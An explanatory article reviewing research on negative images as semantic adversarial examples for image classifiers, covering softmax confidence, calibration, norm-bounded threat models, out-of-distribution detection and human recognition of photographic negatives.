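# Negative images and other semantic adversarial examples as a test of classifier confidence on unfamiliar inputs

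## Classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and horse. Engineers build most classifiers by training a neural network on labelled photographs, and they usually test it on more photographs of the same sort. A negative image swaps light and dark by changing every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 1 − x. People can usually still tell what a negative shows, although almost every pixel has changed. When a classifier gets such a picture wrong, the picture is a semantic adversarial example, which means an input that has been transformed, possibly a great deal, and that people still assign to its original class but the classifier does not. Negatives are very easy to make, so they are a convenient way to test whether a classifier's confidence drops on pictures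 unlike its training data.

Engineers often use a classifier's confidence to decide what to do with its answer. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes deployed vision systems that accept confident predictions automatically, so nobody checks the confident errors. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two cases where low confidence should trigger a fallback. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently detect whether something is blocking the road, and a hospital should pass a case to a doctor when the diagnosis network has low confidence. Both safeguards work only if a network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

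### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes how a neural network usually classifies an image. The main body of the network turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. A last linear layer turns the features into logits, one score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

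Shin and Kim write the linear step as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features for the image x, z is the list of logits, and W and b are numbers set by training. In ViT-B/16, one of the networks in their study, φ(x) has 768 entries and z has 1,000 entries, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax converts the logits by the formula

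p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where p_k is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 4, 2 and 1:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Horse | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
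| Sum | | 64.71 | 1.000 |

The classifier's answer is "cat", with probability 0.844.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels in the division. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 therefore give exactly the probabilities in the table, although every logit is ten lower. If a logit is something like evidence for a class, then a picture with very little evidence for any class can still be classified as a cat with probability 0.844, provided cat leads by the same margins. Narrower gaps lower this probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 give cat a probability of 0.629.

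### Confidence, thresholds and calibration

A classifier's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability, is the largest class probability it outputs, which is 0.844 in the example. With K classes, confidence is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all classes are equally probable. The minimum is therefore one third for three classes and 0.001 for a thousand.

A system with a confidence threshold t gives the classifier's answer if the confidence is at least t and withholds it otherwise. In the example, it gives the answer "cat" at t = 0.8 but withholds it at t = 0.9. Raising t is useful to the extent that wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. In the ideal case described by Shin and Kim, every correct prediction ranks above every incorrect one, so raising the threshold removes all the wrong answers before it removes any right ones. Real classifiers don't rank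 predictions this well, so a fair score has to count both the right answers withheld and the wrong answers given.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Guo and colleagues state the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

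where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. To measure how far a classifier departs from this, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A bin with average confidence 0.9 in which 70% of the answers are right has a gap of 0.2.

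A confidence threshold can be useless even when a classifier is well calibrated. For example, a classifier that gets 70% of its pictures right and assigns confidence 0.7 to every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its successes.

Calibration also depends on the population of images and labels over which the probability in the definition is taken. A classifier that is calibrated on one population may be badly miscalibrated on another. This matters for reading the older literature, where classifiers are usually described as overconfident. In 2017 Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 (also small images, in a hundred classes), compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a much smaller network from the 1990s. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

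That description no longer fits many current networks, at least on familiar pictures. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly, but its ECE was 0.094, against 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy. They also tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made from 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on two other collections of real photographs. For all six networks, confidence rose relative to accuracy as the pictures became less familiar. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same shift brought them closer to calibration or slightly past it, though ConvNeXt stayed underconfident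 even on the hardest pictures. The newer networks' improved calibration on unfamiliar pictures therefore comes partly from two errors cancelling out.

The cancellation is fragile. The same experiments included temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out familiar pictures. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two strongest levels of corruption it made EVA's calibration worse, by 0.018 and 0.034, presumably because it had removed the underconfidence that was offsetting the drift.

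Starting from a large pretrained network seems to help more reliably. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (networks already trained on very large image collections) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted pictures. The researchers also found that improving calibration on shifted pictures often made it worse on familiar ones.

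### Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded threat model

Much of the research on classifier errors concerns deliberately altered images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) broadly defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. To make definite claims about defences, researchers first specify a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

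Most defences assume that the attacker may change an image x into another image x′ only within a fixed distance ε. This is the norm-bounded threat model, and the norm is the rule for measuring the distance. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry δ_i for each number in the image. The two common choices are:

- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, the largest change to any single number.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²), the ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the changes across the whole image.

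The test budgets are small. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of defended and ordinary networks, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.009 each.

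Carlini and colleagues explain that the change is bounded because a small enough change is assumed not to alter what the picture shows. The altered picture therefore keeps the original's label, and nobody has to ask people what they see in it. With larger changes, the original label can't be assumed to still apply.

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step the training program searches the permitted changes for one that raises the network's error as much as possible, and then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem,

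min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, L for its error on an image with label y, S for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over the data.

Adversarial training improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. The defended networks in *VanillaBench* kept between 27% and 64% at the 8/255 budget. They scored 82% to 94% on unaltered pictures, where ordinary networks of matching design did substantially better. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a network from the public RobustBench leaderboard at 70.69% under attack on the same task.

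If the error is small for every change in S, then no attack limited to those changes succeeds, but the formula does not constrain the network anywhere else. A negative image turns a black pixel white, which changes its value by 1, while the L∞ budget allows a change of only 0.031. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that robustness within a norm bound does not imply robustness against more realistic attacks. They still defend studying it, because a network that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail outside it too.

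### New classes and changed appearance

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a classifier was trained on. It can be unfamiliar in two ways. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both with a driving system that has learned to recognise cars in daylight. A bicycle is a new-class input because it belongs to none of the system's classes. A car at night is a changed-appearance input because it belongs to a known class but looks different from the cars in the training data. Negatives of photographs like those in the training data are also changed-appearance inputs.

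Researchers call the arrival of new classes "semantic shift" and a change of appearance "covariate shift". A semantic adversarial example keeps its class, so despite its name it falls under covariate shift. Researchers disagree about how to classify images whose appearance has changed. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noted that some earlier work counted them as out-of-distribution while other work left them out of its tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, treats them as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Counting both kinds of shift as out-of-distribution is more convenient for studying confidence.

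A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to output probabilities for any picture it is given. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, so there is always a most likely class, as *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) pointed out. Each probability is conditional on the picture belonging to one of those classes. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes it as p(C_i | x, x ∈ K), where C_i is a class, x is the picture and K is the set of known classes. In the worked example, 0.844 is therefore the probability of a cat, assuming that the picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse. If the picture shows a bicycle, that assumption is false, but the classifier still calculates the probabilities in the same way.

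Adding a class for "anything else" helps only partly, since nobody can collect training examples of every possible unknown object. The other option is a rule for rejecting inputs. *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives the general form, which is to compute a score for the picture and output "unknown" if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence.

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using a classifier's maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, and this became the baseline for later methods. The hope was that the classifier would spread its probability over many classes when shown an unfamiliar picture. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works using AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing.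 For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with unfamiliar pictures from six other collections, the baseline averaged 93.41.

On ImageNet it did much worse. It scored 80.16 on an easier set of new classes and 75.01 on a harder one. It scored 80.53 on drawings and other artistic renditions of known classes, but only 64.63 on corrupted photographs of them. A slightly blurred photograph may still be easy to classify, and high confidence is then justified. Still, the low score on corrupted photographs does show that confidence by itself is a weak signal that a photograph has been altered.

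Later detectors have not clearly solved the problem. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared nine of them across 13 network designs and found that the newer ones reacted more to changed appearance than to new classes. It also found that many helped little in practice with spotting new classes or catching the classifier's errors. Shin and Kim still treat the maximum softmax probability as the standard baseline for predicting errors, ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it.

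Corruptions such as blur and noise make a picture harder for people to recognise, as well as for classifiers. A negative reverses the brightness but keeps the outlines, so people can usually still name the object even though the picture is unlike the photographs in an ordinary training set. Negatives can therefore test whether a classifier's confidence falls when an input is unlike its training data but still recognisable to people.

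## How a negative image is made, how far it moves and who still recognises it

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) proposed using negatives to test whether a network has learned what objects look like or only what its training images look like. They made each negative by replacing every pixel value x with 1 − x in each colour channel.

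Negation replaces each colour value v with 1 − v, so an orange pixel with red 1, green 0.6 and blue 0 becomes a blue one with red 0, green 0.4 and blue 1. In a file that stores values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the rule is 255 − v. Negation loses no information, because negating a picture twice gives back the original.

Engineers already trained and tested networks on rotated, shifted and noisy copies of pictures. Hosseini and colleagues objected that many of these copies differ only slightly from the originals, so testing on them shows little about how far a network can generalise. Negating a picture changes its pixel values far more than these small alterations do.

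They also introduced the term "semantic adversarial example". A negative meets the definition only if people can still tell what it shows and the classifier gets it wrong.

A year later, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote the definition as a search problem:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x),

where F is the classifier and Ω is human vision. They contrast it with the usual problem, which is to find the smallest change δ for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). The new version puts no limit on the size of the change and requires instead that people see the same object. The drawback is that no program can compute Ω, so a tester has to ask people what they see or make an assumption.

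The formula differs slightly from the 2017 wording, because it requires the classifier's two answers to differ, while the 2017 wording requires a wrong answer. Hosseini and Poovendran add that an ordinary picture the classifier gets wrong counts as an adversarial example with zero change. Their formula excludes this case, because if x* = x, then F(x*) = F(x). The 2017 wording is therefore safer to use.

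Each picture has exactly one negative. Hosseini and Poovendran count this as a weakness, since an attacker can't adjust the transformation until the classifier fails. Their own attack shifts colours and can try many shifts. Having only one negative is useful for a test, because there are no search settings to choose and two laboratories that start from the same pictures will get the same negatives. An attacker also needs no access to the network to make a negative. However, a classifier that recognises negatives correctly has been tested on only one altered version of each picture.

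### What survives and what changes

If two neighbouring pixels have values a and b, their difference is a − b in the original and (1 − a) − (1 − b) = −(a − b) in the negative. Because only the sign changes, every edge stays in the same place and is just as strong, but its light and dark sides are swapped.

Gilad, Meng and Sinha (2009), in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*, note that negation perfectly preserves an image's two-dimensional geometry and its spectral structure, meaning the strength of its coarse and fine detail. If we describe a picture as a sum of waves, negation flips each wave without changing its strength. The average brightness m becomes 1 − m, and the spread of values around the average stays the same.

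Negating an image reverses the brightness order of its pixels. The brighter of any two pixels becomes the darker, so a dark tyre on a pale road becomes a pale tyre on a dark road.

Negating a colour picture also moves each hue half a turn around the colour wheel, so red becomes cyan and yellow becomes blue, while greys stay grey. Converting a picture to grey means taking a weighted average of its three channels, with weights that add up to 1, so the result is the same whether the picture is negated before or after the conversion.

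The formula reverses the stored numbers, not the light that reaches the eye. In *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005) point out that a screen's light output does not rise in proportion to the stored value, and that subtracting from 255 made their negatives darker on average than the originals. Liu and colleagues corrected for this in an earlier experiment by giving both versions the same average light output, and the results were similar. The difference matters for experiments with people but not for a classifier, which receives only the stored numbers.

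### Making negatives in software

CleverHans, a software library of attacks on machine learning models, includes negation in its *attacks module* under the name Semantic. Most attacks in the library, such as MaxConfidence (for classifiers that use a confidence threshold), search for a damaging input, but Semantic only needs one subtraction per value.

The way to compute a negative depends on how the user has scaled the data. Many programs rescale pictures before passing them to a network, often from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 by the formula z = 2x − 1. The negative of x, which is 1 − x, then becomes 2(1 − x) − 1 = −z, so reversing the sign makes a negative on this scale. The Semantic attack reverses the sign of every value when its "center" setting is true; otherwise it subtracts each value from a maximum, normally 1, on the assumption that values run from 0 to that maximum.

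The wrong setting gives inputs that are not pictures at all:

| Range of the data | "center" | Black becomes | White becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | False | 1 | 0 | Correct negative |
| −1 to 1 | True | 1 | −1 | Correct negative |
| 0 to 1 | True | 0 | −1 | Black unchanged, white far below black |
| −1 to 1 | False | 2 | 0 | Black far above white, white turned mid-grey |

In both faulty cases the network receives values that no real picture could contain. Its errors on them are not evidence about negatives.

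The documentation makes this mistake easier to make. According to its general note, data must either be centred or lie between −1 and 1, but the description of the setting gives the second range as 0 to the maximum. The subtraction works only for the range from 0 to the maximum, so a user who follows the note with uncentred data could produce the case in the last row of the table.

"Centred" is also ambiguous. The documentation describes it as data with a mean of zero, which is commonly achieved by subtracting the dataset's average value μ from every pixel. Reversing the sign of x − μ and then adding μ back gives 2μ − x, which equals 1 − x only if μ is 0.5. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in white on black, has an average of about 0.13, so this procedure turns black into 0.26 instead of 1, and white into −0.74 instead of 0. With photographs whose average is close to 0.5, the same mistake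 would be hard to notice.

A tester can catch all these errors by converting the output back to the original scale and checking that black has become white and white has become black. Negating twice does not reveal them, because subtracting the image from the same constant twice returns the original even when the constant is wrong.

### How far a negative moves

The change to a single value is δ = (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x, so the distance it moves is |1 − 2x|. Values near the ends of the scale move furthest:

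| Original value | Negative | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | 1 |

If an image has even one pure black or pure white pixel, the L∞ distance between it and its negative is 1, the largest possible when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual L∞ bound for MNIST is 0.3, which is also the default for several attacks in CleverHans. A digit on a black background is therefore more than three times that distance from its negative.

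An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel is pure black or pure white, negating the image changes each one by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between the image and its negative is then √784 = 28, the greatest possible between two greyscale images of that size. Real MNIST digits have some grey along the edges of their strokes, so their distance from their negatives is slightly smaller.

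Photographs contain more middle tones. For a picture with n values, average μ and standard deviation σ, the L2 distance to the negative is

2√n · √(σ² + (μ − 0.5)²).

If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the L2 distance between the picture and its negative is 32, which is 64 times the L2 budget of 0.5. If the values have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance is about 27.7.

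The exception is a picture with very little contrast. If every value lies between 0.35 and 0.65, making the negative moves no value by more than the MNIST bound of 0.3. If a network's classification is constant within that bound, it must classify the negative the same way as the original. MNIST pictures never qualify, because their backgrounds are black. At the CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, almost no picture qualifies, since every value would have to lie between 124 and 131 on the scale of 0 to 255.

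Negation reverses the brightness order of every pair of pixels that differ, which a bounded attack also cannot do. An attacker with budget ε can darken one pixel by ε and brighten another by ε, closing a gap of at most 2ε. Two pixels that differ by more than 0.6 therefore keep their order when ε = 0.3, and at the CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, so do any two that differ by more than about 0.063. Adversarial training within the CIFAR-10 budget thus never includes images with strong contrasts reversed.

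At this scale, L∞ distance is a poor guide to what people can recognise. If a picture is faded into its negative, every pixel at the halfway point is the average of x and 1 − x, which is 0.5, so the picture is a blank grey rectangle. That rectangle is at most 0.5 from the original, while the full negative is up to 1 away and may be perfectly recognisable. Any L∞ bound of 0.5 or more would let an attacker erase every picture, so raising the bound would not be a sensible way to include negatives in the norm-bounded threat model.

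### The human test

Hosseini and colleagues used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of small photographs of 43 kinds of road sign, to test whether people recognise negatives. They gave ten people a sample of test pictures in four versions: colour, negative colour, grey and negative grey. The participants had to assign each picture to one of the 43 classes, with a sheet showing a representative picture of each sign for reference. Nobody told them that some pictures were negatives.

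| Version | Ordinary pictures | Negatives | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98.48% | 97.31% | 1.17 points |
| Grey | 98.00% | 96.41% | 1.59 points |

People lost very little accuracy on the negatives, whereas the networks in the same study did far worse on them. Random guessing among 43 signs would be right about 2% of the time, so the participants were clearly recognising the signs.

The small drops are harder to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues don't say how many pictures each person saw, so nobody can work out a margin of error. If each of the ten people saw 100 pictures per version, the colour result would mean about 15 errors in 1,000 answers on ordinary signs and 27 on negatives, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The true drop in accuracy might be close to zero, or it might be two or three points. The error rate did rise by more than three quarters in both colour and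 grey, although from a very low starting point. The test can rule out a collapse in human accuracy but is too imprecise to measure a small loss.

The sheet of examples also made the task easier than ordinary naming. Hosseini and colleagues stress that they asked which class each picture belonged to, not what object it showed. They illustrate this with three invented pictures of a diamond, an upside-down triangle and an octagon. None looks exactly like a sign in the dataset, but each shape belongs to only one sign, so people can match them easily. A participant who sees a negative stop sign can ignore the strange colour and look for the octagon on the sheet.

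This is a reasonable comparison with a classifier, which also has to choose from a fixed list. But the people could look at the whole list while they decided and work out which feature separated one sign from the rest. The result is good evidence that negative road signs contain enough information to identify them, but weaker evidence that people would recognise them at a glance on a road.

Road signs are also a favourable choice because their simple outlines and bold symbols are designed to help drivers tell them apart quickly. Phillips (1972), in *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?*, mentions printed words and geometric shapes as patterns that people easily recognise in negative, and road signs consist largely of both. MNIST digits are similar. Hosseini and colleagues ran no human test for MNIST or CIFAR-10, but judged the classes distinct enough for the labels to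 remain correct. That is almost certainly true for digits and probably true for most pictures of ships and trucks, but small, blurry photographs of cats and dogs could be harder to recognise.

### Faces

Faces are the best-studied example of images that are much harder to recognise in negative. Phillips showed 16 undergraduates photographs of famous men, such as Winston Churchill and Alfred Hitchcock, and allowed up to 15 seconds for each. On average, the students identified 2.5 out of four faces in ordinary photographs and 1.1 out of four in negatives.

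Phillips tested whether the many shades of grey in a face make its negative hard to recognise. He copied the photographs onto a film that turns light greys white and dark greys black. Without greys, the students identified 1.9 faces in the ordinary version and 0.6 in the negative, a drop of 1.3 faces, almost the same as the 1.4 with greys present. Having only black and white, as words and simple shapes do, is therefore not enough to make a picture easy to recognise in negative.

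Gilad and colleagues found a more specific cause. In nearly all lighting, a person's eye region is darker than the forehead and cheeks, and negation reverses this. They made composite pictures that were negative everywhere except around the eyes and asked people to name celebrities. Participants named 54.35% of the faces they knew from full negatives and 92.32% from the composites. They named only 13.37% from ordinary eyes on a blank head outline, so the improvement didn't come from the eyes alone. Restoring the mouth instead of the eyes gave no significant improvement over full negatives.

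Each group had only five people, but the effect was very large, and a second experiment with ten other people supported it. The explanation also implies that a face lit from below should be easier to recognise in a negative than in the original photograph. Light from below makes the eye region brighter than its surroundings, and the negative restores the normal order. Gilad and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues that found this effect.

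Researchers still disagree about how much other causes contribute. *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* lists three: misleading shadows that hide the face's three-dimensional shape, difficulty judging the spacing of its features, and unnatural skin colouring. Hue seems to matter little. Vuong and colleagues describe an experiment by Kemp and colleagues in which reversing brightness alone made faces harder to recognise, but reversing hue alone did not.

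### Objects, and how fine the classes are

The damage from negation may be partly specific to faces. In an experiment by Subramaniam and Biederman, also described by Vuong and colleagues, people saw two pictures in turn and judged whether they showed the same item. When only one picture was a negative, people did worse with faces, but it made no difference with chairs. Sormaz (2013) points out that people can usually recognise familiar faces in badly degraded pictures, which makes negation unusual.

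Vuong and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare faces with Greebles, invented three-dimensional objects that share a body plan and differ in the shape of their parts. Twenty people saw faces and twenty saw Greebles, some with surface markings and some with a plain, uniform surface. The clearest effects appeared when both pictures showed the same item:

| Item | Both ordinary or both negative | One ordinary, one negative |
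|---|---|---|
| Faces with natural colouring | 90% correct | 68% correct |
| Faces with a uniform surface | 92% correct | 76% correct |
| Greebles with markings | 94% correct | 83% correct |
| Greebles with a uniform surface | 94% correct | 91% correct |

Negation therefore also makes some objects harder to recognise, especially those with light and dark surface markings. The mixed pairs resemble the task of naming a negative, because people remember objects mostly from ordinary views. However, each picture appeared for only a quarter of a second or less, and telling one Greeble from another is much harder than telling a ship from a horse.

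Whether people can still label a negative image correctly depends on the label. They can see that a face in negative is a face, even when they can't tell whose it is. Pallett and Meng (2013) found that negation profoundly impaired people's ability to tell men's faces from women's, while earlier research suggested that it does not impair the recognition of facial expressions. The same negative could therefore be a fair test for an expression classifier but not for a gender or identity classifier.

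Even broad categories, such as faces, are harder to recognise in negatives. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* measured electrical brain activity while people watched pictures whose contrast gradually rose. A response specific to faces appeared at 5.1% of full contrast for ordinary pictures and 10.8% for negatives. It reached its full-contrast level at 22.6% for ordinary pictures and 69% for negatives. A test that uses low-contrast negatives may therefore be harder for people than one would expect from the outlines.

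Checking that the object in a negative is clearly visible isn't enough to show that people can still recognise it. *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* (Webb, 2021) reviews cases in which negative faces stood out more than ordinary ones but were harder for people to recognise.

### When the class depends on shade or colour

Sometimes a negative image looks like a different class. A white chess king becomes a black one, and a black bear becomes a pale bear that a person might reasonably call a polar bear. If a classifier does the same, a score based on the original label will count its answer as an error, even though it agrees with what people see. Under the 2017 definition, the picture isn't a semantic adversarial example, because people no longer see the same object in it.

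In other cases the negative removes a cue without pointing to a different class. A lemon and an orange differ in shape, but people mostly tell them apart by colour, and in negative both become shades of blue. Someone who knows the picture is a negative could work out the original colour, but other viewers might reasonably be unsure, and low confidence from a classifier would then be appropriate.

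Hosseini and colleagues thought the original labels still applied to negatives of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the road signs, but warned that this might not hold for a dataset with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet. Some of ImageNet's thousand classes are species or breeds whose coats and plumage help to identify them. Hosseini and Poovendran later conceded that people find negatives harder to recognise than pictures with shifted colours. They cite Phillips's experiment on famous faces, which doesn't establish how much harder a truck or frog would be to recognise in negative.

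Before using ImageNet negatives, a tester would need to have people label them without seeing the originals, and keep only the negatives that most people still assign to the original class. Grouping closely related classes, so that any breed of dog counts as "dog", would keep more of them but also make the classifier's task easier.

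## What counts as passing: the right label or low confidence

Suppose a classifier labels a negative image of a ship "truck" with confidence 0.4. The label is wrong, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would withhold it. Researchers who study unfamiliar pictures disagree about whether this should count as passing.

The argument for using negatives to test confidence has four steps:

1. A guarantee within a norm bound doesn't apply to pictures outside it, and a negative is almost always far outside.
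2. No training set contains every way in which a known object's appearance can change.
3. A classifier will therefore meet pictures that its training gives it no good basis for labelling. A wrong label on such a picture is forgivable. A wrong label with high confidence is not, because a confidence threshold won't catch it.
4. The tester knows what a negative shows, and can therefore count the confident errors.

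Hosseini and colleagues defend the claim about training sets by arguing that test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so a network can do well by matching most of them to similar pictures it has already seen. A large change to the pixels can make this matching fail. They accept that engineers can train a network on any particular transformation, but not on every new kind of input it will encounter in use. They add that varied training data are expensive to collect for some critical applications, such as driverless cars.

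The weakest step in the argument is the one from ignorance to low confidence. A network learns its confidence from the same photographs as its labels, so if missing data are an excuse for a wrong label, perhaps they are also an excuse for misplaced confidence. One answer is that low confidence is a much smaller demand, because a network can lower its confidence for every kind of alteration, whereas to label every altered picture correctly it has to cope with each kind separately. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks can learn to do this, since good calibration on familiar pictures doesn't show that they can.

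### Why a known label helps

Random noise is also unlike any training photograph, but it has no right label. Every answer is therefore wrong, and a test on noise can only measure how confident the classifier is. With negatives, a tester can also check whether the confidence was justified. If a classifier is calibrated on negatives, its high confidence is not a fault.

Pictures of new classes have the same limitation as noise. None of the classifier's labels is right, so it can pass only by having low confidence. A well-known test with such pictures is ImageNet-O, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. They took pictures of objects outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes and kept those that a standard network, ResNet-50, had classified with high confidence.

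Confident errors are more excusable on ImageNet-O than on negatives. Softmax probabilities rest on the assumption that a picture belongs to one of the listed classes. That assumption is false for every picture that truly belongs in ImageNet-O, but it is true for the negative of a known object, so a confident wrong answer on a negative is an error within the task the classifier was built for.

ImageNet-O results exaggerate how often ResNet-50 is confidently wrong about new classes in general, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept the pictures that fooled that network. Negative images made from an ordinary test set aren't selected this way.

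It is also hard to be sure that a picture belongs to none of a thousand classes. *ImageNet-OOD* points out that ImageNet-O includes pictures of pastry dough, although "dough" is one of the thousand. A classifier that confidently answers "dough" is right, but the test counts it as wrong. To avoid such mistakes, the *ImageNet-OOD* researchers spent 20 hours choosing 637 new classes by hand and another six hours reviewing the pictures. A negative image, by contrast, already has a label, and the tester only has to check that people still agree with it.

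### Three possible standards

A test on negatives could require the classifier to recognise the object, require it to withhold its answer, or accept either. The table applies each standard to the negative of a ship, where "confident" means above the threshold:

| Classifier's answer | Must recognise | Must withhold | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ship", confident | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "Ship", not confident | Pass | Pass | Pass |
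| "Truck", not confident | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Truck", confident | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Hosseini and colleagues count only the right label as passing, because people can do the task. They measure accuracy, which doesn't depend on confidence. They think a network should find whatever feature best separates the possible classes in the picture at hand, as a person would. They suggest that networks designed to compare a new picture with a few examples might be able to do this.

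Research on confidence thresholds emphasises withholding an answer when confidence is low. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) presents a training method after which a threshold can separate most attacked pictures from clean ones. But its error measure is more lenient than the table's middle column, because it counts a wrong answer only if the confidence passes the threshold and doesn't penalise a confident right answer on an attacked picture.

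Some researchers do want a warning about every change in appearance. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) aims to detect changes in image statistics whatever the images are used for, partly to help keep imaging systems accurate. This makes sense for equipment, since a hospital would want to know that its scanner had started producing different images even if the classifier still read them correctly.

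*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the clearest example of a test that accepts either the right label or an abstention. In this contest, defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers may submit any picture that unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle, however far it is from an existing photograph. The model may abstain on any adversarial picture, but a single confident error breaks the defence. Requiring unambiguous pictures ensures that the label is right, as the norm bound does elsewhere. A negative of a clear bird photograph would probably be allowed.

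For a test of confidence, the best choice is to accept either the right label or low confidence. Requiring the right label would fail a classifier that reported its uncertainty, and requiring low confidence would fail one that had learned what ships look like well enough to recognise them in negative. But a model that abstained on everything would also pass, so the tester has to check that it answers ordinary pictures.

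### Benchmarks that want opposite things

Requiring a classifier to withhold a label on negative images conflicts with full-spectrum out-of-distribution detection, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A full-spectrum detector should flag new classes but accept known classes even when their appearance has changed. If ships are a known class, a detector that flags a negative image of a ship has made an error.

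Yang and colleagues showed how much this matters with a small network trained on MNIST digits. They measured how well its confidence separated digits from pictures of letters, which were a new class. When all the digits came from MNIST, the AUROC was 88.77. When they added digits from two other collections, one containing photographs of house numbers, the AUROC fell to 32.54. At that score, the network was usually more confident about a letter than about a digit.

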